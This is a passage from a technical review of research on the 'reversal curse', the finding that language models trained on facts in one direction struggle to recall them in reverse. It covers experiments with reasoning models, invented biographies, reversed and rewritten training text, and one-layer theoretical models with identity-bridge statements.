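Reasoning first nearly closed the gap between the two directions for GPT-5:

| GPT-5, on facts it had stored | Forward | Reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
| With reasoning | about 95% | about 93% | 2 points |

Reasoning also raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall, by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. However, it did not narrow the gap between directions for Gemini 2.5 Flash or for Google's smaller Gemma 3 models. The Gemma models had no special training in reasoning and wrote out their steps only because they were prompted to.

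Reasoning made the answers of models specially trained in it more consistently correct. Calderon and colleagues therefore ruled out, as the main cause of these models' improvement, that reasoning makes answers more varied and so makes one of them more likely to be right. Reasoning also let these models give the right answer for 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning lets a model answer simple factual questions that it could hardly ever answer without it. One reason is that recalling related facts first makes the answer easier to recall.

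That kind of help depends on what the training text contained, and the text about the invented celebrities did not include the reverse order. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their reasoning model on 30 of the name-first celebrities and tested it on 30 others. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with sixteen tries at each question. With reasoning it did better, but its accuracy on a single try was low, and it remained well behind a model that had the facts in context.

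A second experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues suggests why reasoning helps more with Wikipedia facts. They replaced the names of real categories with invented ones and separated two kinds of reversed statement. The model could infer the first kind by combining other facts from its training, but could get the second only by reversing the original statement. Reasoning was much more effective for the first kind. Real people, films and places have many connected facts, so a model that reasons about them can often infer the answer from those facts. GPT-5 may therefore still be unable to reverse an isolated fact, even though its remaining gap is small.

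Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. They improved accuracy by favouring lines of reasoning whose factual statements were all correct.

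## Invented biographies, reversed text and rewritten text

Tests on real people leave it unclear what a model read in pretraining, and fine-tuning tests add a few facts to a model that has already done most of its learning. Pretraining a new model on invented people avoids both problems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program chose the names and facts at random, except for the place of work, which depended on the employer. It drew each sentence from about 50 templates. One of the people, Anya Briar Forger, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta.

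This design addresses the main doubts about fine-tuning. Max H had argued that a fine-tuned model has to overcome what it learned earlier about a name, but these models had no earlier training. The name always comes first in the standard biographies, so the order of every fact is known. Allen-Zhu and Li could also check that the models had stored the facts. When the pretraining text contained five biographies of each person, with different wordings and shuffled sentences, the models correctly answered more than 96% of forward queries about people who were not in their practice questions. With one biography per person, they correctly answered 9.7%. Weak learning therefore cannot explain a failure on reverse queries in the five-biography version.

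The models were small and used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the reverse test with models about five times larger and biographies of up to five million people, and got almost identical results. Even those models are tiny by current standards, so the experiment is stronger evidence about pretraining than about model size.

### Asking for the name

The reverse queries asked for a person's first or full name. The hardest gave only the birth date, while the easiest gave all six facts and asked for just the first name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on these questions and their answers for half of the people, then tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero even on the easiest questions, whether they mixed the training questions into pretraining or added them afterwards.

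Some questions have no unique answer. There are only 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, so even a model with perfect knowledge could name the intended person from a birth date alone only about half the time. The six facts together, however, almost always identify one person. There are only 400 first names, so random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time, and a score close to zero is about chance level.

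A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 only 30 facts stated in both orders to learn from, but Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on reverse queries about 50,000 people, and the models still could not answer such queries about anyone else.

Some versions of the biographies repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so the name came after some of the facts as well as before them. Evans had described this pattern as containing both orders. Accuracy still stayed near zero, probably because by the second sentence the model can copy the name from the first, so connecting the name with the birth date would hardly improve its prediction.

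Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the first mention of the name to the second sentence, the third sentence or the end, so that at least one fact came before it. They point out that asking for the name is then no longer a reverse query, because the question follows the order of the training text.

They conclude that generative language models cannot search their knowledge in reverse, "period". This conclusion is too strong because their models had to answer immediately. The reasoning model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained found some names by recalling candidates and checking each one.

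### Facts that a model can state but not use

Besides reverse queries, the models also failed questions about birth months and subjects of study that they could already recall almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month and which of two people was born in a later month. For a harder comparison, they gave each of the 100 subjects of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked who had studied the luckier subject, or by how much the two scores differed.

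Some models trained only on direct answers. Others also saw examples with a hint, in which the answer began by stating the relevant months or subjects. The table gives their accuracy on new people after training on questions about 50,000 others:

| Question | Guessing | Direct answer, no hints in training | Direct answer, hints in training | Hint written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
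| Later month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The models needed far more training than the tasks seem to require. Sorting months into odd and even involves only twelve cases, yet after training on 10,000 people, only 75.9% of direct answers were correct. Training with hints did little to improve direct answers. A larger model trained on 2.5 million examples chose the luckier subject 69.7% of the time, clearly better than guessing, but got the difference right only 1.2% of the time.

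The order of the training text also affected some forward queries. The biographies gave each birth date as month, day and year, and a model that could recite the whole date often failed to give the year alone. The slides for *Physics of Language Models* report 100% accuracy for the full date and 20% for the year. When the biographies always named the employer before the place of work, the models could give the two in that order 98% of the time but in the opposite order only 5% of the time. In both cases, the model had learned to predict the later item from text that already included the earlier one.

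Writing out a hint helps with comparisons because each hint answers a forward query. "What did Anya Forger study?" includes the name, so the model can answer it and then compare the results. A reverse query leaves out the name, so the model has no forward query to start from unless it first guesses a name.

### The sentence before

To see whether deployed models had the same weakness, Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a sentence from a Jane Austen novel and asked for the next sentence or the previous one. They also tested biographies from Wikipedia, four-character Chinese idioms with one character missing, and pairs of lines from well-known Chinese poems. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, report these scores for GPT-4:

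| Forward task | Score | Reverse task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence, *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9% | Previous sentence | 0.8% |
| Next sentence, five other Austen novels | 31.7–42.7% | Previous sentence | 0.3–0.9% |
| Birth date from name | 99% | Name from birth date, city and occupation | 42% |
| Last character of an idiom | 90.6% | First character | 17.6% |
| Next line of a poem | 66.5% | Previous line | 7.3% |

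The Wikipedia comparison favours the forward direction because it included only people whose birth dates GPT-3.5 could already give. The novels do not have that problem. Their text is the same wherever it appears, so a model rarely reads two neighbouring sentences in the opposite order. But people might also struggle to recall the previous sentence of a novel, so Allen-Zhu and Li added the idioms. They estimated, without testing people, that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would supply an idiom's first character more than 80% of the time.

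However, GPT-4 could often find the verse that comes before a given Bible verse. It recalled the given verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. This works because online texts of the Bible put the numbers both before and after the verses. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar failures in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B in October 2024, and later in Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. But they gave examples instead of new scores. A model that reasons before answering could also avoid the reverse step by reciting a passage from an earlier point until it reaches the sentence in the question.

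### Training on reversed text

If a model learns only the order in which it sees text, one remedy is to train it on every text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) made a backward copy of each training text, shuffled the copies with the originals and ran ordinary next-token training on both.

They compared four ways of making the copy. The table shows each one applied to a shortened version of their example sentence, assuming that the tokenizer splits "Pfeiffer" into "Pfe" and "iffer" and keeps every other word as a single token.

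| Method | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Original | Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Token reversal | iffer Pfe Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
| Word reversal | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
| Names kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Tom Cruise |
| Random segments | Mary Lee Pfeiffer / in Syracuse to / born / Tom Cruise was |

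Token reversal lists the tokens from last to first. Word reversal keeps the pieces of each word together. The third method keeps names whole by using a separate program to find the names of people, places and organisations, then reverses everything else word by word. The last method cuts the text into segments of random length, up to a chosen maximum, and reverses the order of the segments but not the words inside them. A special marker, shown as a slash in the table, separates the segments. The cuts fall in different places each time the text comes up in training, so a name that is split once may be whole the next time.

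The model still processes text from left to right, but in the backward copy Cruise's name comes after his mother's, so the loss now includes the probability of his name given hers. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language. The model can distinguish the two languages by their word order, so training on the backward copies does not make it write English backwards.

### Why names must stay whole

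When a user asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, the model has to read her name in the normal order and produce "Tom" before "Cruise". Word reversal instead trains it to produce "Cruise" and then "Tom" after reading "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". The model learns to link the two people by their backward names, but it must still somehow match those with the normal names.

Golovneva and colleagues measured how much this matters with 10,000 pairs of invented names made from code words. The models saw every pair in the forward order and half of them in the backward order as well. The test covered the other half in the backward order:

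| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Random segments of up to two words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments of up to five words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word reversal almost solved the task for two-word names but failed for longer ones. Random segment reversal worked perfectly once the segments could be as long as the names. Standard training failed completely, even though the models had seen 5,000 pairs in both orders.

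In the tests on invented biographies, each model could start a name only with the word that had come first in its reversed text. Given all six facts about a person, a model trained with word reversal produced the last name 99.3% of the time but never the full name. A model trained on reversed text that kept names whole produced the full name 99.0% of the time but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. None of the methods affected forward queries much.

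But none of them enabled the models to find a name from the birth date alone, where accuracy stayed at or near zero. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the reversed biographies put the name near the end, so the models learned to predict it from all the facts together. Three facts were often enough, with 87.8% accuracy when the reversal kept names whole. So even a model trained in the right direction may fail when the question contains much less information than the training text.

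Training on reversed text also helped in fine-tuning on invented celebrities. When the name had come before the description in training, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights never produced the name from the description after standard fine-tuning. It succeeded 89.7% of the time when the reversal kept names whole, and 99.0% when it kept random segments of up to 25 tokens whole. When the description had come first and the model had to produce it from the name, the scores were 4.0% with standard fine-tuning, 6.0% with names kept whole and 70.0% with random segments. Keeping only names whole still breaks up descriptions, whereas a long enough segment can contain an entire description. The reversal therefore has to keep whole any text that the model will have to produce as an answer.

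### The same data or the same computing

Reversed copies double the amount of text to process, so a fair comparison needs two baselines. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens in both directions, or two trillion in total. They trained both baselines only in the normal direction. The data-matched baseline used the same trillion tokens once, while the compute-matched baseline used two trillion tokens, which took as much computing as the two-direction training but included twice as much original text.

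They tested the models on real celebrities and their parents, without fine-tuning. An answer counted as correct if any of the allowed tries contained the right name. The last column is an average over nine standard tests of language and knowledge:

| Training | Child from parent, one try | Child from parent, ten tries | Parent from child, one try | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, same data | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 47.5 |
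| Standard, same computing | 0.9% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 49.4 |
| Reversed, some names kept whole | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 47.6 |
| Reversed, random segments | 1.6% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 48.8 |

Keeping names whole roughly quadrupled the score for naming a child in one try, but it was still below 4%. The models were small and correctly named few of these parents or children in either direction, so the experiment shows an improvement on real facts but does not show that the method would eliminate the reversal curse in a large model. Finding the names was slow, so Golovneva and colleagues did it for only 5% of the reversed text and used word reversal for the rest. They expect more pretraining to raise the reverse scores further, since these were still rising when training ended.

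Reversing text in random segments raised the average score on the standard tests by 1.3 points when the amount of text was fixed, but lowered it by 0.6 points when the amount of computing was fixed and new text was plentiful.

### Rewriting facts in ordinary language

Adding ordinary sentences that state each fact the other way round also provides the missing direction. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest using a language model to rewrite training documents this way. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash could reverse facts in context but not after fine-tuning on them. Building on this, they tested a version of the idea in which a model made the inferences in context and its output was added to the fine-tuning data.

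They used a local prompt and a global prompt. In the local prompt, they gave the model one training sentence and asked for statements that followed from it, with worked examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global prompt, they gave it the whole training set and asked for the consequences of one document given all the others. The local prompt is enough to reverse a single fact, while the global prompt also lets the model combine facts from different documents.

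On reverse queries about the invented celebrities, fine-tuning with the added inferences did about as well as putting the whole dataset in context, which scored nearly 100%. The test only compared the right name with three wrong ones, which is easier than producing the name. For the hierarchy of nonsense categories, fine-tuning with the added inferences often did better than putting the documents in context. Some inferences remained hard, particularly those about categories that appeared in only one training fact.

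The added text worked better when Lampinen and colleagues split each document into separate sentences for training. They suggest that if a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second. The same explanation would fit the biographies that repeated the name in every sentence. A reversed statement may therefore help little if it directly follows the original.

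### Practice with the form of a question

The form of a question, as well as its direction, can prevent a model from using a stored fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (October 2026) described a similar failure on forward queries. They taught small models the capitals of invented countries in statements such as "The capital of X is Y" and then asked for the capitals in different ways. One test used a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which still puts the country before the capital.

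The training had two stages. In the first, one model was trained on a set of facts written only as statements, and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions, dialogue and commands. In the second, both were trained on identical statements of new facts, which they could then complete more than 99% of the time. On the list form, which neither model had been trained on, the statement-only model scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%. Longer training on the new statements did not help the statement-only model.

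The earlier practice helped even when it used false facts or wasn't about capitals. Models scored 63.9% on the list form after practice with wrong capitals and 90.0% after practice with currencies. They had learned something about how to respond to a type of request, and could apply it to facts they learned later. But the model trained on five forms scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is", which shared little wording with the practice forms.

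Jang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the model's internal state just before the answer, a list of numbers computed from the text so far. When they replaced the state produced by the list form with the one produced by the statement form, the model that had failed answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. Its weights therefore already contained the facts, but the list form had not activated them. The opposite replacement reduced its accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%.

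The biography experiment is evidence against explaining the reversal curse in the same way, and against expecting practice with reverse queries to cure it. Practice with 1,000 invented countries was enough to make new facts available through new forms of request, but practice with reverse queries about 50,000 people did not help the models answer such queries about the other 50,000. All of the requests that Jang and colleagues tested gave the country and asked for the capital, so the models could use a connection they had already learned. For a reverse query, models seem to lack the connection.

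### Providing the direction or learning to infer it

One objection to reversed and rewritten text is that it only supplies the missing direction and does not teach a model to infer it. Golovneva and colleagues found evidence for this when they took a model pretrained on a trillion tokens of reversed text and fine-tuned it on the name-first celebrities in the normal order only. It scored 0.0% on the reverse queries, so pretraining on text in both directions had not taught it to reverse a new fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues similarly found that models trained by hiding words seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

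The objection is weaker for the method that Lampinen and colleagues used, because a model works out the reversed statements before training on them. But it does so in context, with reversals as worked examples, and a fact that arrives later in one order would need the same treatment. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising exception. Its method reached about 50% on reversal tasks by adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which do not contain the reversed fact.

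Rewriting the training text can be enough in practice, because users need correct answers and have no reason to care whether a model inferred them or was trained on them directly. A company that fine-tunes a model on its product manuals can rewrite every fact that customers are likely to ask about, and the experiments show that good coverage works. Rewriting is less useful when nobody can predict the questions. With six facts about a person, a question could use any of 63 combinations to ask for the name, and the failure on birth dates shows that training on one combination does not guarantee success on another. Rewriting the predictable facts also doesn't help a model make unexpected connections between facts that appear in its training data in only one order.

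Coverage also requires more computation. Reversed text doubles the processing for each document. Rewriting requires generating new text with a capable model and then training on it. The global prompt is especially compute-intensive because it includes the whole training set each time, which is possible for a few thousand short documents but not for a pretraining collection.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Jeon and colleagues warn that swapping the two sides of a statement does not always give a valid inverse. Mechanically reversed text avoids this problem because it presents the original claim backwards and adds no new one.

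Allen-Zhu and Li also recommend letting a model search for relevant documents when it answers a question. This needs no extra training and puts the fact in context, where models can usually reverse it. But the search system has to find the right document from the description alone.

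## A one-layer model in which the failure can be proved

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Hanlin Zhu, Baihe Huang and colleagues (2024) derive the reversal curse from the training of a one-layer model, because large models have too many weights for a direct derivation. They prove that training on "A → B" raises the weight from A to B but leaves the weight from B to A unchanged, an effect they call weight asymmetry.

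The model is a cut-down transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads sentences of three tokens, such as "Alice → Bob", meaning that Alice's husband is Bob, or "Bob ← Alice", meaning that Bob's wife is Alice. Its task is to predict the last token from the first two. What it learns about the names fits into a table of weights, with a row for each name in a question and a column for each possible answer. To answer a question about Alice, the model turns the weights w in her row into probabilities:

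p(Bob | Alice →) = exp(w(Alice, Bob)) / Σₓ exp(w(Alice, x))

The sum runs over all M tokens in the vocabulary. All weights start at zero, so every token starts with probability 1/M.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of four names and two arrows, so each token starts with probability 1/6. With a learning rate of 0.6, one training step on "Alice → Bob" raises the weight from Alice to Bob by 0.6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.5 and lowers the other five weights in Alice's row by 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. Bob's row does not change, because Bob appears only as the answer. With more steps, the probability of "Bob" after "Alice →" approaches 1. But if no training sentence begins with Bob, Bob's row stays at zero, and the probability of "Alice" after "Bob ←" remains 1/6.

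### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every name is a single token, that the weights start at zero and that the table is trained directly. In a real transformer, the table is a product of several matrices, so changing one row can change others. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues allow for some of this interaction in a simpler model, which represents names as random vectors that overlap slightly. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the loss on the missing direction stays high however far the training loss falls.

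A more serious restriction is that the arrow has no influence on the one-layer model's answer, because the arrow is the last token of the question and that token does not attend to itself. The training data includes many pairs in both orders, from which a model could learn that ← is the inverse of →. But this model gives the same answers after either arrow, so no number of examples could teach it the rule. The theorem therefore shows that forward training does not change the reverse weights. It does not show that a model able to use the arrows would fail to learn to reverse facts. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) likewise describes the result as holding under special settings and assumptions.

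Hanlin Zhu and colleagues partly addressed this gap by training 24-layer models with the GPT-2 architecture on 200 pairs of made-up entities. They gave 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The models learned the training sentences almost perfectly. Averaged over ten runs, the right answer for the missing direction of the 60 pairs was no more probable than a random token. The weights for that direction had stayed close to zero, as in the theory.

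### Separate matrices and the nuclear norm

The proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues also simplifies the transformer layer by merging two of its matrices. The value matrix extracts information from each token, and the output matrix turns that information into scores for the possible answers. Theorists often merge the two because this does not change which functions the layer can compute, but it can change which of those functions the model learns in training.

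*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with symbolic versions of facts about where people live and what language they speak. The 80 people were divided into 20 groups of four. The one-layer models were trained on where everyone lived, but on the language of only one person in each group. A model with separate matrices correctly inferred the languages of the other three, while a model with a merged matrix fitted the training data equally well but could not infer any of them.

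Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends towards some more than others, which is called implicit bias. Huang and colleagues prove that both models tend towards weights that put every right answer ahead of every wrong one by a fixed margin while keeping a norm small. For the model with a merged matrix, this is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the model with separate matrices, it is the nuclear norm of their product.

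The nuclear norm measures how many distinct patterns a matrix contains and how strong they are. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, in each of which all the rows are multiples of one another. In the standard way of splitting a matrix into such patterns, each has a strength called a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of these strengths. Take this small matrix:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
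| **Row 1** | 1 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

A two-by-two matrix with three 1s and one 0 needs two patterns, with strengths of about 1.62 and 0.62, so its nuclear norm is about 2.24. If the 0 becomes a 1, the rows are identical and the matrix needs only one pattern, of strength 2. Filling in the missing entry therefore lowers the nuclear norm from 2.24 to 2 but raises the Frobenius norm from 1.73 to 2. Training that favors a small nuclear norm can fill in an entry that no training example covers.

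### Two couples and forward facts only

Ma and colleagues applied this result to the reversal curse. They used a one-layer model with separate matrices and fixed its attention so that the name and the relation in a question count equally. If the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan, solving the minimisation problem for these two facts gives the weights below. The model scores an answer by adding the row for the name to the row for the relation.

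| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| **Carol** | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| **Bob** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dan** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **"husband"** | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The rows and columns for the names form four blocks of four weights each. The top right block holds the weights from wives to husbands, which store the forward facts. Asked for Alice's husband, the model gives Bob a score of 0.58 + 0.17 = 0.75 and everyone else −0.25.

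A reverse query depends on the bottom left block, which leads from husbands to wives. Ma and colleagues assume that the row for "wife" is the negative of the row for "husband", so "wife" adds 0.17 to both women's scores and subtracts 0.17 from both men's. The model therefore gives Alice and Carol the same score, 0.17, when asked for Bob's wife. These scores favour the women but don't identify which of them is married to Bob. Ma and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that this tie occurs for any number of couples, provided the minimisation problem has a single solution. Separating the matrices is therefore not enough to remove the reversal curse.

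### Adding the identity bridge

The remedy is to add statements that map each person to themselves, which Ma and colleagues call an identity bridge. The idea comes from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025), which studied models that learn "a leads to b" and "b leads to c" but cannot go directly from a to c. Lin and colleagues argue that nothing in such training makes the model treat b as an answer and b in a question as the same thing. When they added "b leads to b" to connect the two, their models could answer some of the questions that go from a to c.

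With an identity statement for each of the four people, the weights become:

| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Bob** | −0.14 | −0.58 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| **Dan** | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| **"husband"** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The block from husbands to wives is no longer uniform. When asked for Bob's wife, the model gives Alice a score of −0.14 + 1 = 0.86 and Carol −0.58 + 1 = 0.42, a margin of 0.44. Bob and Dan score lower, at −0.14 and −1.14. Ma and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that the right answer always scores highest, again provided the problem has a single solution.

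The small matrix from the previous example shows why. For each block, consider the difference between the weight for the right person and the weight for the wrong one. With the bridge, training requires this difference to be at least 1 in the forward block and in both identity blocks. If the reverse block stayed at 0, the four differences would form a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and raising the 0 lowers its nuclear norm. Without the bridge, training requires a difference only in the forward block, so any difference in the reverse block would add a second pattern and raise the norm. The reverse difference stops at 0.44 rather than 1 because a stronger link from Bob to Alice also raises the score for "Alice" when the question is only about Bob's name.

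The reverse lead of 0.44 is smaller than the forward lead of 1, but further training increases both in proportion. When the forward lead reaches 10, the reverse lead is about 4.4, which makes Alice about 80 times as probable as Carol. Ma and colleagues also trained one-layer models on ten couples. The weights matched the theory, and with the bridge the model answered every reverse query correctly.

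### The assumption about inverse relations

The proof represents "wife" as the negative of "husband", so the model does not have to learn that the two relations are inverses. It represents identity by zero, the sum of the two. Ma and colleagues justify this with a well-known finding about word vectors, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. The difference between two of these vectors can represent a relation, as in "king − man + woman ≈ queen". If a relation is a fixed shift from one vector to another, its inverse must be the opposite shift, as *BoxE* (2020) notes for one family of models that store facts this way.

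Language models do not represent all relations as fixed shifts. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on eight family relations and found such shifts only for husband and wife. In the models that could reverse facts, a matrix described each relation better than a shift did, and swapping its rows and columns gave the matrix for the inverse relation. The assumption of a fixed shift therefore suits the two couples in the example better than it suits relations in general.

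The example also shows what the assumption contributes. If the model had learned nothing about the word "wife", the word would add zero to every score, and the scores for Bob's wife would be Bob's own row. Alice would still score 0.44 higher than Carol, but Bob would score higher than both, so the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The bridge links Bob to Alice, but the model must also have learned what "wife" means to choose a woman over Bob.

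### The test on a language model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights. They paired real first names at random to make 100 married couples and, for a second task, 100 pairs of parent and child. Training on forward facts alone left reverse accuracy at about 0%. With the bridge, it rose to nearly 50% on both tasks. (The abstract that Ma and colleagues published on the conference website gives 40%.)

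The wording of the bridge determined whether it worked. In the language model, the plain form "The name of Alice is Alice" failed completely on reverse queries. The successful training set contained three kinds of statement:

| Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is Bob | Gives the forward fact, repeated six times |
| The wife of Alice's husband is Alice | Links Alice to herself through both relations |
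| The name of Bob is Bob | Links Bob to himself |

Ma and colleagues derived the longer form from the task Huang and colleagues studied. A model that has learned that Mike lives in Japan can infer that he speaks Japanese if it has also learned that other people who live there speak it. Similarly, it can treat "Alice's husband" as someone whose name is Bob and whose wife is Alice. Bob's name is also Bob, so his wife should be Alice too. In the one-layer model, the bridge and this inference task lead to the same minimisation problem, but the language model could reverse facts only with the longer wording.

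The longer wording also gives the model a shortcut. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the answer is the name that follows "wife of", so a model can fit the statement by copying that name, without knowing anything about the marriage. Asked for the wife of Bob, it will then answer "Bob". Within a few training steps, the models were copying the name almost every time. The share of copied answers fell to about 10% within the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again. With the plain form of the bridge, the model ended up copying about 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues found the shortcut hard to remove and cite it as a reason for the gap between 50% and 100%.

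The length of the names had a large effect as well:

| Kind of name | Example | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 34 | Nearly 100% |
| Two tokens | Sophia | About 50% |
| Three tokens | Catalina | 10% |

The proof treats every name as one token, and the method worked almost perfectly when each name was one token. Most real names have several tokens, and different names can share tokens, which creates further difficulties.

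Reverse accuracy also depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and favours a small nuclear norm too. It was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. Ma and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates and weight decays for their main experiments, so the 50% result is for a well-tuned model. They also kept the statements about each couple in the same training batch, which may have made the couple easier to learn.

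### Whether the method uses reversed data

Ma and colleagues say that their method needs no reversed training data, which is true in the sense that no training statement has the model predict Alice from Bob. But "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains the model to produce Alice, the source of the forward fact, after the inverse relation "wife". Standard forward training never does this, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal failed whenever the model did not have to predict the source. Predicting the source is not sufficient, though, because "The name of Alice is Alice" also requires it, and reversal still failed with that form.

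Inside the model, the statement may be even closer to reversed data. If the model computes that "Alice's husband" is Bob before it answers, then training on the statement strengthens the link from its internal representation of Bob to the answer "Alice", which a reverse query needs. Training would then supply the reversed fact even though the text omits it.

Every couple in the test had its own bridge statement, so the experiment does not show whether the model had learned a general rule about husbands and wives. A stronger test would give bridge statements for some couples and ask about others. Detkov and Thomson (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*. They took about 512 people and their relations from the Wikidata database, renamed the people, and fine-tuned four language models with between 270 million and 4 billion weights. Some of the facts were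 about who preceded or succeeded whom. The training text combined two relations without naming the person in between, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". It could therefore include statements that go from a person to their successor and back, but Detkov and Thomson left out every such statement that passed through a fact they meant to test.

The models could still infer about 45% of the withheld inverse facts, compared with about 1% when the text named the person in between. They had apparently learned from facts about other people that "successor" and "predecessor" cancel out, so they did not need a separate bridge for each tested fact. Detkov and Thomson explain this with a model in which each relation is a matrix acting on a person's vector. If applying "successor" and then "predecessor" returns enough different people's vectors to where they started, the two matrices must be inverses,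 including for the withheld pair. When the text names the person in between, each matrix can fit its own relation's facts separately, and nothing forces the two to be inverses.

The same method failed for parents and children. Going from a person to their parent and back to a child may lead to a sibling. In the test by Ma and colleagues, each parent had only one child, which may be why their parent–child task worked as well as the one on couples. These successes therefore concern one-to-one relations. The 45% comes from a single training run per model, and Detkov and Thomson had the models choose the most probable name from the database instead of generating one freely.

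### Whether the curse is inherent

Ma and colleagues say their result challenges the view that the reversal curse is a fundamental limit of autoregressive models. A model trained on both orders can answer both questions, so the limit would have to be that next-token training cannot teach a model to reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. The theorem by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues seemed to support this view, but their model had a merged matrix and ignored the arrows. The results with bridge statements are evidence against the view. Detkov and Thomson's results are the clearest, because their models reversed facts that had no bridge of their own.

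Kim and colleagues provide further evidence from models they trained from scratch, without any bridge statements. They invented 1,000 families of ten people. For half of the families, the training text gave all the relations. For the other half, it gave the sons and daughters but left out who the fathers and mothers were. All 27 models learned the training text perfectly. With little weight decay, they could not supply the missing parents. With strong weight decay, some became nearly perfect while others still failed, and some of the successes and failures differed only in their random seed.

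These models had seen 500 families in both directions, but the number of two-way examples cannot be the whole explanation, since practice on 50,000 people did not help the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained. Reversal may have been easier with the families because each person appeared in several connected facts, which the model could combine, and because every question included the family name, which left only three possible answers for each relation. Kim and colleagues also used much simpler text, and reversal succeeded only when they penalised large weights heavily. Nobody has yet shown which of these conditions a model needs to reverse facts from ordinary text.

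The only part of the original view that still holds is that training on forward facts alone does not teach a model their reverses. Theorem 3.3 proves this for one-layer models, even with separate matrices, and every experiment on isolated facts agrees with it. To learn the reverse of a fact, a model needs something else in its training that connects the two directions.

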